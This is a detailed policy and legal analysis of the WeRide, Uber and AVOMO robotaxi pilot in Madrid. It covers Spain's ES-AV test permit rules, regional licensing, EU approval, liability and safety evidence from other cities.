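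WeRide says it guards against someone taking over its cars by encrypting all data transmissions and controlling who has access. These measures help against outside hackers but do less to address concerns about WeRide itself, or about pressure on it from the Chinese state, because a supplier that can update the driving software can also change how the cars behave. An on-board safety operator provides some protection for now, but the companies plan to remove the operator.

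WeRide says its vehicles collect images of streets and architecture. It can cite its anonymisation and its statement about cross-border transfers as safeguards, but anonymising faces does not hide a police station or a military site. China is careful about such data at home, where WeRide gets its high-definition maps from a company with a surveying licence.

WeRide's promise not to transfer data also leaves a gap, because it covers personal information and mapping data but does not mention models trained on them. OSW notes that Chinese regulators themselves worry about the export of insights drawn from vehicle data, such as estimates of traffic around military units. WeRide could keep every Madrid recording in Europe and still send Guangzhou what its software had learned from them. Most of that would be harmless, such as how to drive through roundabouts, but an outside auditor would have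 to examine the models and the analysis as well as the servers.

The risk depends heavily on the size of the fleet. OSW cites a January 2026 article reporting that one in ten new cars sold in Europe in December 2025 was Chinese. Twenty supervised vans therefore add very little to the number of Chinese vehicles with cameras on European roads. A robotaxi films more than a private car because it works all day and needs to detect everything around it, and hundreds of them in one city would build a far more detailed record.

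Spain has not barred WeRide from its roads for being Chinese. The DGT granted the test permit, which the companies called the GXR's first national approval in the EU, according to TNW. *Chinese autonomous taxi technology enters European markets* (2026), from the Chinese state-run outlet People's Daily Online, goes further, calling the GXR "EU-compliant". That term is too broad to be useful, since a van can meet technical standards while its operator breaks data-protection law.

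In January 2026 the European Commission proposed cybersecurity rules that would allow the EU to restrict suppliers it considers high-risk, and it included connected and automated vehicles among the technologies of concern. If the EU applied such restrictions to WeRide, they could take effect after AVOMO or another investor had already paid for hundreds of vans.

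## Spain's test permit and what it allows

The permit the companies announced on 10 September comes from the ES-AV programme, the DGT's framework for testing automated vehicles on public roads. The DGT's *Instruction VEH 2025/07* (2025), which replaced a 2022 instruction, contains the rules. The rules apply to vehicles at any stage before they enter service, from early prototypes to models nearly ready for approval.

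In general, an automated test vehicle needs a permit to use Spanish roads, even when a person does all the driving. The permit covers early drives that only collect data, so WeRide's vans needed one before they could start mapping.

Tesla apparently skipped this step when it filmed a Model 3 crossing Madrid with its Full Self-Driving software, which a driver must supervise. According to the law firm WFW, the media reported that Borja Carabante, the city's mobility councillor, said Tesla had neither the DGT's authorisation nor the council's permission.

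### The three phases

Applicants can start in whichever phase suits their technology. They can spend up to two years in a phase before they need a renewal.

| | Phase 1: controlled testing | Phase 2: extensive testing | Phase 3: pre-deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | New, or tested only in simulation or restricted areas | Ready for continuous use over wider areas | Close to entering service |
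| Vehicles on the road at once | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | More than 10 |
| Area | Set roads and limited hours | The system's whole operational design domain | The system's whole operational design domain |
| On-board safety operator | Always | Always | Only if the system's design requires one |
| Who may ride | The applicant's staff, technicians and mechanics | Outsiders too | Outsiders too, depending on the safety evidence |
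| Insurance | €5m | €10m | €10m |

Phase 3 is open to systems that have already gone through extensive testing or something similar. It is also open to systems with full EU approval, which a company may want to check on Spanish roads first. Systems with partial approval can enter too, for instance when the EU is still writing the rules for some of their functions.

The biggest difference between phases 2 and 3 is that the driver's seat could be empty during phase 3 tests, because a Level 4 system may be designed to work without an on-board safety operator. The DGT can still require one as a condition of a particular permit. It is less clear whether phase 3 requires a remote safety operator. Luis A. (2026) reports that it does in *Madrid se prepara para los robotaxis*, an article for the Spanish technology site Teknófilo, but the wording in the English version of the instruction is only that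 one "may be required".

### Three ways into the programme

Applicants must also show that the vehicle is safe enough to test. They usually do this through an assessment by an independent technical body, either a laboratory established in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or a centre that the DGT has accredited. The assessors examine how the vehicle operates and what could go wrong. They can follow the EU's guide to testing automated vehicles or, in phases 1 and 2, the DGT's own procedure.

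A company that already has a test permit from another state in the European Economic Area can ask the DGT to recognise it if the vehicles and tests are similar. This probably didn't help WeRide much. *WeRide, Uber, AVOMO secure Spain's first L4 autonomous passenger vehicle permit* (Sia, 2026) lists Belgium and France among the countries where WeRide's products have permits. But the companies called the Spanish permit the GXR's first national approval in the EU, so the Belgian and French permits presumably cover other vehicles. WeRide's Swiss permit wouldn't qualify, because Switzerland is outside the European Economic Area.

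Projects that would have a significant effect on Spain's transport system and its position in the field can also use a special route, open only in phases 2 and 3. The applicant submits a safety assessment and safety data from real operations, which can be outside Europe. In exceptional cases the DGT can accept the company's own declaration, or a permit from a country outside the European Economic Area, instead of the assessment. That country must have joined the Geneva or Vienna convention on road traffic, and its roads, signs, traffic and safety record must be similar to Spain's.

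WeRide could have used its driverless service in Abu Dhabi as evidence, since the United Arab Emirates has joined the Vienna convention. But the DGT would also have had to accept that driving there is similar to driving in Madrid, which is debatable. WeRide's record in Guangzhou apparently wouldn't count, because mainland China has joined neither the Vienna nor the Geneva convention.

There is a reasonable case for the special route. A system that has carried passengers for months with nobody at the wheel has produced evidence that a test track can't, and making the company start again would delay the project and add little new information. But the company gathers the data itself, so if the DGT also accepts a self-declaration, the vehicle can reach Spanish streets before any independent body has examined it. The companies haven't disclosed which route they took, so it is unclear whether an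 independent body assessed the GXR for Madrid.

### What goes into an application

The DGT's *Guía de documentación para solicitudes de pruebas en Programa ES-AV* requires applicants to name a person in charge of the tests, identify each vehicle by its chassis number, and document whether they own, rent or otherwise hold the vehicles. The DGT should therefore know who owns the 20 vans, although the companies have not told the public.

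The applicant then describes the automated driving system, including its sensors and exact software version. The vehicle needs a recorder that stores data from the driving system or, failing that, from the moments around a crash. A signed declaration must confirm that the test vehicles have the same configuration as the one that went through the technical assessment.

WeRide will keep changing its software and hardware. For each software update, the permit holder must send the DGT a statement of what changed, and the vehicle needs another check if the update affects the original assessment. The holder can ask to add vehicles without a new application, but only if they are in the same category and have the same systems as those already on the permit. GXRs with the new lidar models due in 2026 might not qualify if the first 20 have the old ones.

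For the tests, the DGT recommends a written report that justifies the chosen phase and describes the test zone, with a link to a digital map. The report should also define the operational design domain and include a safety plan covering driving, fleet operations and cybersecurity. In the instruction, the DGT pays particular attention to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. If the system has limitations around them, the applicant must describe these limitations and explain how it will compensate for them.

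Each safety operator must have held a driving licence for the relevant type of vehicle for at least two years. The applicant must also declare that its operators know the technology, have had the necessary training and can control the vehicle in any conditions. Training certificates are optional, so the DGT is relying on the company's word about the people who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, which seems a weak check for such an important job.

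Finally, the applicant pays a fee and provides proof that each vehicle is insured for accidents in Spain. The DGT has three months to decide.

If the DGT met that deadline and issued the permit shortly before the announcement on 10 September, the companies applied in June at the earliest. They may therefore have announced their commercial pilot, on 2 June, before applying to test the cars.

### What is known about the September permit

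The DGT keeps a public register of the tests it has authorised. Luis A. found the permit there, numbered FVA-02/2026, in the name of Avomo Cars and linked to WeRide and Uber. It covers 20 Level 4 vehicles. The next permit, FVA-03/2026, belongs to Waymo and covers 16 vehicles.

AVOMO is named on the permit, and under the DGT's rules the applicant is ultimately responsible for the safe operation of the vehicles. Safety operators must also work for the applicant, though they need not be its exclusive employees. If Avomo Cars is the sole applicant, this rule supports the guess that AVOMO provides the safety operators, directly or through a contractor. A permit holder also cannot transfer its permit to another company. If AVOMO left the partnership, WeRide and Uber would need to apply again, even for identical tests with the same vans.

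The companies' "first phase", with 20 supervised GXRs, refers to their own project and not to phase 1 of the ES-AV programme, which allows only three vehicles.

The permit must therefore belong to phase 2 or 3, but neither Luis A. nor the coverage of the announcement specifies which. Phase 3 seems more likely, because Lamor reported that about 20 vans had gone out onto the streets, and phase 2 allows only ten on the road at once. But Lamor did not report that they were all driving at the same time, so a phase 2 permit could perhaps list 20 vans and let the companies use them in shifts.

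The companies' remaining steps in the test programme depend on which phase they are in. If they are in phase 2, they can't test with an empty driver's seat until they submit a final report and obtain a phase 3 permit. If they are already in phase 3, they may only need the DGT to change the conditions of their existing permit.

These accounts also omit the permit's area and expiry date, though the register may well contain them. EVMagz, citing the same register, reported that a Tesla permit, FVA-03/2025, allowed 19 cars to drive anywhere in Spain until November 2027. AVOMO's permit can't last more than two years without an extension, so it should expire by September 2028 unless it is extended. Lamor described the zone where the vans were driving, but the permitted area could be larger. If it isn't, the companies will need the DGT's approval to test in the city centre, and the decision will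 depend partly on how the earlier tests went.

WeRide, Uber and AVOMO can still claim Spain's first permit for Level 4 passenger vehicles, although Tesla received a permit earlier, because Tesla's is for a driver-assistance system. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Wins Big New Testing Approval in Spain* (2025) gives the Tesla permit's start date as 27 November 2025, more than nine months before the WeRide announcement.

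### Can members of the public ride during the tests?

The ES-AV programme allows the public to ride in test vehicles. In phase 2, people who don't work for the applicant may travel in the car as long as a safety operator is on board. Phase 3 also allows public passengers, depending on the safety information from earlier phases or tests. The DGT gives public passengers ("pasajeros públicos") as an example of a stage in a test plan, after mapping and operation.

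It is less certain that AVOMO's permit allows public passengers. The companies listed mapping, route validation and readiness testing. None of these involves passengers, although readiness testing could include practice rides with staff. The test plan AVOMO submitted may include a later stage for the public, but the companies have not published the plan.

Residents of Alcobendas or Hortaleza could therefore ride in a GXR before the commercial service starts. The instruction contains no rule about charging them for rides. A passenger in the back seat would be evidence that the tests had advanced, but not that WeRide and Uber had met their deadline for commercial rides.

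### Who counts as the driver

Hombrados (2026) reported in November for the public broadcaster RTVE, in *Madrid ensayará los coches autónomos entre dudas sobre accidentes, seguros y responsabilidad*, that the tests were beginning amid doubts about accidents, insurance and civil liability. The DGT's instruction settles some of these doubts for the present tests. The on-board safety operator counts as the driver for all purposes, even when the software is steering. AVOMO, as the applicant, remains responsible for safe operation overall and must keep the insurance in force.

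The rules are much harder to apply when no operator is on board. They define a remote safety operator as someone who does not drive the car, but another clause makes that person responsible for driving at all times and requires them to be ready to take full control, and a third treats them as the driver. WeRide's remote workers in China look after 40 cars each, and nobody can be ready to take full control of 40 cars at once. To test without on-board operators in Madrid, the companies would need either far more remote staff or the DGT's agreement to a looser reading of the full-control requirement.

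If the connection to a remote operator fails, the permit holder has to ensure that the car can either continue safely or perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and the DGT lets the holder choose between the two.

### Stickers, incidents and reports

Each test vehicle must carry an official sticker, a rule the DGT repeats in *Distintivo Programa ES-AV*, its list of the sticker's suppliers. The sticker goes inside the windscreen, in the lower left corner, and shows the number plate, the permit number and a QR code that links to the programme's web page. It is at most 97 millimetres across, which makes it hard to read on a moving van. Companies may also put larger copies on the sides.

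The permit holder must tell the DGT immediately about any collision or serious failure and send a detailed report within 24 hours. The report must cover the time and place, whether the system detected the problem beforehand, what the safety operator did and whether the car performed a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It must also include data from the event recorder and at least 30 seconds of video or sensor data from before the incident, which should let the DGT check the company's account.

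Every six months, the permit holder also reports how far each vehicle has travelled and how much of that distance the system drove, broken down by road type, day or night, and bad weather. The holder must also count system disengagements, operator takeovers, minimal-risk manoeuvres, traffic offences, and encounters with police and emergency services.

Some of these figures will be difficult to interpret. Each company sets its own threshold for sudden braking or acceleration, so a low number could result from either smooth driving or a high threshold. Driving manually to map streets adds to a van's total distance but produces no takeovers, so the distance the system drove will be more useful than the total.

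The first half-yearly report will come too late to inform a launch in 2026. Companies submit these reports in the month after each period ends, so the first would be due in January 2027 if the DGT uses calendar half-years, or in spring 2027 if it counts from the date of the permit. By the end of 2026, the DGT will have received any incident reports from AVOMO, but perhaps no systematic record of how often the operators had to step in.

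At the end of the tests, the holder submits a final report covering all collisions and their causes, the collisions the vehicle avoided, and any cybersecurity failures. The report must also compare the system's safety with that of similar vehicles driven conventionally, if those figures are available. The companies will need this report to renew the permit or move to another phase.

The DGT treats regular publication of basic data about each test as a priority. It may also publish extracts from the half-yearly and final reports with the main results, but the instruction does not require this, and the DGT must leave out information about the technology or anything covered by intellectual property. Companies can publish more voluntarily. AVOMO and its partners would do well to publish the number of takeovers and the distance driven by the system, and to explain how they measured both, because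 their service needs public trust.

The DGT can suspend or revoke a permit at any time for reasons of safety or traffic flow. Grounds include a serious incident, driving outside the permitted area, a manufacturer's recall, repeated failure to report and lapsed insurance. The vehicles must then stay off the road until the DGT has checked that they meet the safety requirements.

### Why "operating licence" is misleading

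WeRide calls the September permit an "operating licence", and others used similar wording on the day of the announcement. Internet Info Agency's *WeRide, Uber, and AVOMO Secure Spain’s First L4 Autonomous Passenger Vehicle* (2026) had "Operating License" in its full headline. Awan (2026) wrote in *Spain grants first national Level 4 autonomous passenger vehicle permit* of a permit for vehicles "to operate on public roads". Alvarez (2026) used "operating permit" in *WeRide, Uber, and AVOMO receive Spain's first national permit*, but listed the mapping and testing that it covers.

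The phrase has some basis in the rules, because the DGT's instruction uses "operations" for what test vehicles do on the road. A company with permission to test therefore has permission to operate in that narrow sense, but not to sell rides. "Test permit" is more accurate, since the instruction's title refers to "authorisation of testing" and even phase 3 is for the period before a service starts.

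Some of the coverage has already confused permission to test with permission to deploy. Sia called the permit Spain's first national authorisation for Level 4 "Robotaxi deployment" and wrote that "dozens" of GXRs would take part at first, while the register lists 20. Otero (2026) announced in the headline of *Confirmado*, an article for the motoring site Motorpasión, that the DGT had authorised Uber's autonomous taxis and that people would be able to order them before the end of the year. The DGT had authorised tests, and the date was the companies' own conditional target. *Uber recebe autorização para testes de condução autónoma em Madrid* (2026), from Portugal's public broadcaster RTP, correctly described the permits on the first day as licences to carry out tests.

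## The legal steps from test drives to paid and driverless rides

WeRide, Uber and AVOMO plan to charge passengers in Madrid and, later, to remove the operator from the driver's seat. These steps are legally separate, so a company could sell rides with an operator on board or give free rides without one. Charging depends mainly on transport licences, which the Region of Madrid controls. Removing the operator depends on vehicle approval and traffic law, which the EU and the Spanish government control.

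### Who decides what

| Authority | Charging passengers | Emptying the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No direct role | Sets the rules for approving automated driving systems |
| Spanish government, including the DGT | Decides whether test vehicles may carry the public | Writes the traffic rules, authorises driverless tests and registers the cars |
| Region of Madrid | Issues VTC licences and regulates VTCs and taxis | Would have to deal with licence rules that assume a driver |
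| City councils | Issue taxi licences | Manage local streets and stopping places |

The councils' powers are the least clear. Madrid's mobility councillor doesn't object to controlled pilots, but complained that Tesla's 2025 drive lacked the council's permission. However, WFW explains that a DGT test permit is valid nationwide and lists the urban roads a vehicle may use. Councils therefore appear to have little scope to require a second permit. A council probably can't veto the driving software, but it can decide where a van may stop or wait. The current test zone covers parts of two council areas, Madrid and Alcobendas.

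Under the test rules, the DGT decides whether to grant a test permit. The regional government has formal power only once a company wants to charge fares. Some coverage, including Crónica Central's *Uber, WeRide y Avomo obtienen el primer permiso en España* (2026), has overstated the region's role in the tests by crediting the September permit to both the DGT and the regional government.

### Paid rides with an operator on board

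A company needs a transport licence to carry paying passengers in Spain. Taxis can pick people up in the street, but Uber's passengers will book in advance, so a VTC licence suits the service better than a taxi licence. AVOMO's parent group already runs a large VTC fleet in Madrid.

The region's VTC rules are based on a 1998 regional law on urban transport, according to Comunidad de Madrid's *Memoria extendida del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de decreto* (2023). The regional government approved its first full VTC regulation on 10 January 2024. According to Comunidad de Madrid (2024), VTCs may not seek customers in the street or carry markings that could make people mistake them for taxis. Companies must run a free telephone line adapted for customers with disabilities, and one in ten authorised vehicles must be wheelchair-accessible. The regulation also allows shared rides,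 in which each customer pays for a single seat at a price known beforehand.

Most of these rules would suit a robotaxi. Booking through an app avoids the ban on seeking customers in the street, and a van with several passenger seats could offer shared rides, but the word "Robotaxi" on the door might break the rule on markings. If the region applied the accessibility rule to the robotaxi fleet alone, two of the first 20 vans would need to take wheelchairs, rising to 20 in a fleet of 200. The GXR's wide doorway would help, but a wheelchair user also needs a ramp or lift and a way to secure the chair.

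VTC drivers must also pass a test on digital devices, the Spanish language and the region's most important places, according to Comunidad de Madrid (2023). An on-board safety operator could take this test.

A supervised robotaxi could probably run under a VTC licence, because the DGT already counts the person in the driver's seat as the driver. AVOMO or its parent could presumably assign existing licences to the vans, so the region might not need to issue new ones.

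One difficulty is that the DGT's definition comes from its test rules, and the region's transport inspectors could take a different view of someone who mostly watches. Another is that the ES-AV programme covers vehicles "before they are put into service", which does not easily describe a van that sells rides every day. The companies could reply that charging a fare does not affect road safety, and that the programme expressly allows public passengers in its later phases.

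The second difficulty would remain even if the operator drove by hand, because the van would still need its test permit. Such a service would also hardly count as a robotaxi pilot. A supervised paid service may need no new legislation, but the DGT and the region would have to interpret their existing rules generously, and neither has publicly said it will.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

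The "C" in VTC stands for *conductor*, or driver. It is unclear who should take the region's test when a car has no driver, or whether such a car still qualifies for a VTC licence.

One solution would be to treat the remote safety operator as the driver, as the DGT does during tests. The language requirement would still make sense, because a passenger stuck in a stopped van needs to talk to someone. The other driver requirements would fit poorly, because one remote worker can't drive dozens of cars at once.

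The region could instead exempt approved automated cars from the driver rules. That would be quicker, but national transport law also describes a VTC as a car hired with a driver, so the region may not be able to make the change alone. A separate robotaxi licence would take longest to write. It would let the authorities set conditions suited to a driverless fleet, such as response times when a van blocks a street. They would also have to decide how many robotaxis to allow, which matters a lot to taxi owners.

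Taxi licences would not easily solve this problem, because councils issue them and the taxi rules are also written for cars with drivers. But the region can limit what councils do. In an undated announcement of taxi reforms, the Comunidad de Madrid said councils would not be able to restrict discounts on fixed-price journeys. If the region wanted robotaxis to work as taxis, it could try to overrule reluctant councils in a similar way.

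### What the regional government has said and done

The regional government licenses VTCs and is also a partner in the pilot. The companies can expect it to be sympathetic, but it will have to judge a project that it has already promoted.

In an undated statement from the Comunidad de Madrid, the region's transport minister, Jorge Rodrigo, called autonomous mobility a "lever of innovation" that could reduce accidents and improve traffic flow. He also spoke of progress in the regulatory framework that "will allow" future deployment, which suggests that the rules he had in mind did not yet allow it.

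When the Comunidad de Madrid presented the automated bus in Leganés, it said the bus had a driver on board because national rules required one. The DGT has since loosened those rules for some tests.

On the day the companies announced their permit, the regional government claimed in a headline that the region "will be the first in Europe" with a service of autonomous cars and taxis (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Zagreb's commercial robotaxi service had opened five months earlier, so the claim was wrong unless the region meant something narrower.

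In October, Rueda (2026) wrote in *Robotaxis en Madrid* that the region had authorised an initial deployment of up to 100 autonomous vehicles. No official text confirms this, and the DGT's register listed only 36 robotaxis that month. The figure may be a regional goal or a limit for several companies. It is not good evidence that WeRide and Uber are allowed to sell rides.

The licensing question still seemed to be open on 2 December. El Español's opinion article *La automatización de los vehículos para el sector del taxi no admite* (2026) referred to the region's decision to promote a pilot project and argued in its headline that automation allows no shortcuts and needs regulation now. There would have been little reason to call for regulation if the region had already published a full set of robotaxi rules.

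### EU approval of the driving system

A carmaker normally obtains type approval for a model from one EU country's authority and can then sell it throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2022/1426 de la Comisión* (2022) added a procedure for automated driving systems. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, such as robotaxis, as well as vehicles on fixed routes and automated parking.

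The manufacturer must show that the system poses no "excessive risk" to passengers or other road users. The regulation defines excessive risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations within the operational design domain. WeRide would therefore have to show that the GXR is at least as safe as a comparable human-driven service on the same kinds of streets.

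Assessors look at three kinds of traffic scenario. Nominal scenarios are ordinary, foreseeable situations. Critical scenarios involve rare events or difficult conditions, such as heavy rain or low sun blinding a camera. Failure scenarios involve a fault in the driving system or the vehicle. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system and report how its vehicles perform in use.

The safety operator in the first phase of the Madrid pilot has no real equivalent in this regulation. The EU's "on-board operator" does not drive, but can ask the system to stop safely, approve a manoeuvre while the car is stationary or, after an emergency stop, have the system move the car at up to 6 km/h. An approved vehicle with a driver's seat can switch between manual and automated driving only when it has stopped, whereas the safety operator in Madrid is there to take the wheel in moving traffic.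 To go from supervised to driverless service, the companies therefore have to bring the vans under a different set of rules as well as remove the operator.

The 2022 regulation left the approval of complete vehicles in unlimited numbers for later. Under the EU's general rules for small series, a manufacturer can put up to 1,500 passenger cars of one type on the EU market each year. The Commission planned to adopt the requirements for unlimited production by July 2024 but missed that date. The 1,500 limit comes from the original rules, and any amendment adopted in 2025 or 2026 could have changed it.

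The limit would not restrict the Madrid service for some time, since "hundreds" of vans is well within it. It would matter more to WeRide's plans for the rest of Europe. At 200 vans per city, one year's allowance would supply only seven cities, and any other operator that bought GXRs in the EU would use part of it.

Type approval would not give the companies a right to operate in Madrid, because the regulation leaves EU countries free to regulate how automated vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in local transport. The EU has common rules for approving the technology, but, as Rueda wrote, Europe has no unified law for the commercial operation of driverless cars.

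### Spain's unfinished rules for driverless cars

The main Spanish text is a draft decree from the Interior Ministry, *Real Decreto XXX/YYY, de XX de YY, por el que se modifican*, whose number and date are still blank. It would change Spain's general traffic and vehicle regulations to allow fully automated vehicles on the roads outside a test programme.

The draft's most important change is to treat the automated driving system as the driver under many traffic rules while it is active. The system's "holder" would have to make sure the car obeys those rules. The system could operate only within its operational design domain, which the authorities would record in the vehicle register and on the car's registration document.

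Before registering such a car, its holder would need EU type approval and a Spanish certificate that the car obeys the country's traffic rules. A technical service chosen by the traffic authority would normally carry out the checks. The draft also lets the authority accept self-certification under conditions it has yet to write. Like the DGT's special route into testing, self-certification could save time but leave the car without an independent assessment.

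The draft would also require a van to leave the carriageway before stopping if its system can't continue, unless an operator could safely take control. This is stricter than letting the van stop in its lane with the hazard lights on, and a badly damaged van may not be able to comply. Many narrow streets in central Madrid also have nowhere to pull over.

Much of the detail would come later in two manuals, one setting the conditions for driving safely on public roads and the other explaining how to certify a vehicle. The traffic authority would have up to 24 months to publish them after the decree took effect. If that happened on 1 January 2027, the manuals might not appear until around the end of 2028. Companies would find it hard to complete certification before the second manual was published.

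The decree has already taken longer than expected. In September 2025, WFW wrote that the draft's wording pointed to a start in 2025, but the DGT told the firm informally that there was no precise timetable. No available report shows that the government has approved it since. Lamor's September 2026 article on "slow regulation" and Rueda's account a month later both suggest that Spain was still relying on the test programme. Until the decree or a similar rule takes effect, the companies have no ordinary way to run a driverless service.

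International law is less of an obstacle. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has long required every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats an automated driving system as meeting that requirement if it complies with technical rules and with national law on its operation, which Spain does not yet have.

### Who pays after a crash

Spain's motor liability law generally requires a driver to compensate anyone they injure, because driving itself creates a risk. A defect in the vehicle does not excuse the driver, and the victim can claim directly from the vehicle's insurer. If a GXR hit a cyclist in Hortaleza, the cyclist should therefore not have to prove that WeRide's software made a mistake, as long as a human counts as the driver.

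In the current tests, the on-board safety operator is the legal driver, and AVOMO has overall responsibility. The insurer would pay the cyclist first and could then try to recover the money from WeRide if defective software caused the crash. The three companies have probably agreed in their contract how to share such costs, but they have not published the contract.

The safety operator could also face prosecution. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. A worker who has watched a screen for hours and then has one second to react is poorly placed to prevent a crash, but may still get much of the blame.

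Charging a fare would not by itself change who counts as the driver. It would let injured passengers rely on a contract as well as the motor insurance, and could involve Uber more in a dispute. Uber might argue that it only connects passengers with a fleet. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar description in 2017, when it classed an Uber service in Barcelona as transport, but that case was about regulation and doesn't settle who pays for a robotaxi crash.

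During driverless tests, a cyclist making a claim could name the remote safety operator, but that employee could be legally responsible for several moving cars at once.

The draft decree would treat the system as the driver under traffic rules. Software can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so penalties would presumably fall on the system's holder. The draft does not amend the motor liability law, which was written for human drivers. The insurer would most likely still pay an injured cyclist, but lawyers could argue about whose liability the policy covered. Parliament could remove the doubt by making the vehicle's owner or the system's holder liable in every case. Germany already holds a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries, whoever is driving.

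WeRide itself will soon face greater liability under a new EU product liability directive, which expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 20 vans already in Madrid arrived before that date, but any that arrive after it would be covered. Because WeRide is based outside the EU, an injured person could also claim against the company that imported the van. If AVOMO imports the next batch, it could be liable for a software defect even though it did not write the software.

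These uncertainties help explain the doubts about insurance and liability that Hombrados reported in November. The uncertainties are manageable with 20 supervised vans and €10m of cover, but insurers will find it harder to price cover for a driverless fleet until it is clear whose mistakes they are insuring.

### The DGT's warning and the end-of-2026 target

Uber set its target before the Madrid partnership received its permit. In February, *Madrid to launch driverless taxis in 2026* (Thykjaer, 2026) reported that Uber would deploy autonomous vehicles in the city before the end of the year. The companies have kept that target date, subject to conditions, but the DGT has warned that moving from tests to the market will take a long time, as Lamor reported in September.

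The DGT's view deserves more weight, because the DGT authorises the tests and belongs to the ministry drafting the traffic rules. Both sides could still be right, since the companies can meet their target with a few supervised rides, while the DGT's warning seems to describe the route to a regular, driverless business.

| Milestone | What the companies would need | Possible by 31 December 2026? |
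|---|---|---|
| Free public rides with an operator | A test permit that allows public passengers | Yes, if AVOMO's permit allows it or the DGT changes the conditions |
| Paid rides with an operator | The same, plus a VTC licence or special regional permission | Yes, but only with quick cooperation from the DGT and the region |
| Driverless tests | A phase 3 permit that does not require an on-board operator | Very unlikely |
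| Regular paid driverless service | EU approval, Spanish rules and certification, and a licence that works without a driver | No |

Paid driverless rides could start sooner if the DGT authorised driverless tests with public passengers and the region let the companies charge for them under a special exemption, with national approval if necessary. The test rules do not mention fares, so they do not clearly forbid this. But it would turn a test programme into a commercial service before Spain had finished its own rules, and nothing suggests that the DGT is willing to allow this.

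The DGT has up to three months to decide on a new test application, so one submitted in early December might not receive an answer until March 2027. The companies can realistically start paid rides this year only if their permit already allows public passengers, or if they asked for the necessary changes in the autumn.

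## Safety evidence from other cities and what Madrid can add

WeRide has run cars with no one in the driver's seat in at least four cities, and in Dubai it went from supervised to driverless rides in under four months. No crash rate is publicly available for any of these services. The best evidence that driverless cars can crash less often than human drivers comes from Waymo, which uses a different system. Twenty vans in Madrid can't drive far enough in a few months to show whether the same is true of WeRide's vehicles.

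### From supervised to driverless rides in Abu Dhabi and Dubai

| Step | Abu Dhabi | Dubai | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised public rides through Uber | December 2024 | December 2025 | Target: end of 2026 |
| Driverless trials | May 2025 | Permit in February 2026 | No date |
| Paid driverless rides | 26 November 2025 | 31 March 2026 | No date |

In Abu Dhabi, WeRide and Uber took almost a year to remove the person from the driver's seat, although WeRide had been running robotaxis there since 2021. *WeRide launches fully driverless robotaxi trial operations in Abu Dhabi* (Awan, 2025) reports that driverless trials started in May 2025. *WeRide cleared to run fully driverless robotaxis in Abu Dhabi* (Saha, 2025) reports that the commercial permit followed on 31 October. *Middle East's first fully driverless commercial robotaxi operations begin in Abu Dhabi* (James, 2025) reports the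 launch, which Uber said began with routes on Yas Island, a leisure district.

The service expanded to downtown Abu Dhabi on 12 February 2026 with safety operators in the cars. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the service covered about 70% of the city's core areas, including Corniche Road and part of the highway to the airport. WeRide was therefore removing operators one area at a time, even though it already had a driverless permit in the city. If it did the same in Madrid, driverless rides in Alcobendas and Hortaleza would not mean that the vans were ready for the narrow streets of the centre.

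Dubai moved faster. Its Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) and WeRide announced their partnership in April 2025 and then began testing. According to Dubai Media Office's *RTA Launches Pilot Autonomous Robotaxi Service in Collaboration with WeRide and Uber*, the first public rides were in the beachside districts of Umm Suqeim and Jumeirah, with a specialist in each car. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International dated the driverless trial permit to February 2026, and Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *WeRide Launches Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service in Dubai* dated the first paid driverless rides to 31 March.

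On the day the supervised rides began, the RTA announced that driverless service would start in "early 2026", so it couldn't have based that date on the rides' results. It is also WeRide's partner in the pilot, and Dubai wants a quarter of all journeys to be autonomous by 2030. The RTA may have had good evidence from its private tests, but its announcement includes no crash or takeover figures, so outsiders can't check why it was satisfied enough to grant the permit.

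WeRide took about eight months in Dubai to get from the partnership announcement to supervised public rides. At that pace, supervised public rides in Madrid would start in February 2027. To meet their target of the end of 2026, the companies would have to move faster than WeRide did in Dubai, where the transport authority was keen to help.

WeRide has about 600 robotaxis in the Middle East, up from just over 100 in December 2025, but according to Saha it planned to have 1,000 there by 2026. WeRide doesn't state in its third-quarter results how many of the 600 run with no one in the driver's seat.

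### Guangzhou and the Zurich area

In China, the GXR began running without a safety operator even sooner. According to EqualOcean's *WeRide and Farizon to Deliver 2,000 Robotaxis by 2026*, driverless commercial service began in Beijing four months after the van's launch in October 2024, and in Guangzhou in August 2025. On 4 September 2025, WeRide announced round-the-clock driverless service in Guangzhou's Huangpu district. Monika (2025), in *WeRide's GXR model put into 24/7 fully driverless Robotaxi service in Guangzhou*, reported that passengers could travel between any two points there. WeRide now also covers all of Tianhe and Haizhu, two busy central districts.

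WeRide's experience in Guangzhou is probably its most useful for Madrid, because traffic there is dense and passengers choose their own destinations. It is hard to learn much from it, however, because WeRide's results include rides per car and growth in registered users, but no distances, crashes or stoppages.

Switzerland's road signs and traffic rules are closer to Madrid's, but the Swiss services are small. The driverless bus at Zurich airport carries employees on a dedicated route between staff gates, as WeRide described it at its launch in January 2025. That is much easier than city driving. The 20,000 "Level 4" trips in the Furttal may have had an operator on board. If they averaged five kilometres, they would total about 100,000 km, which is too little to measure how often the cars injure someone.

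### What is public about WeRide's crashes

WeRide mostly describes its safety record in days and kilometres. In 2025 it cited "over 2,000 days of safe operation", a figure that doesn't account for the number of cars. Its count of 40 million kilometres of autonomous driving by early 2025 is more useful. Over that distance, average American drivers would have been in about 37 injury crashes reported to the police. No available source gives the number of such crashes involving WeRide's cars, or how much of the distance they drove with an operator on board, though WeRide presumably has both figures. The company also offers a *Safety Report*, which it presents as an account of its engineering practice.

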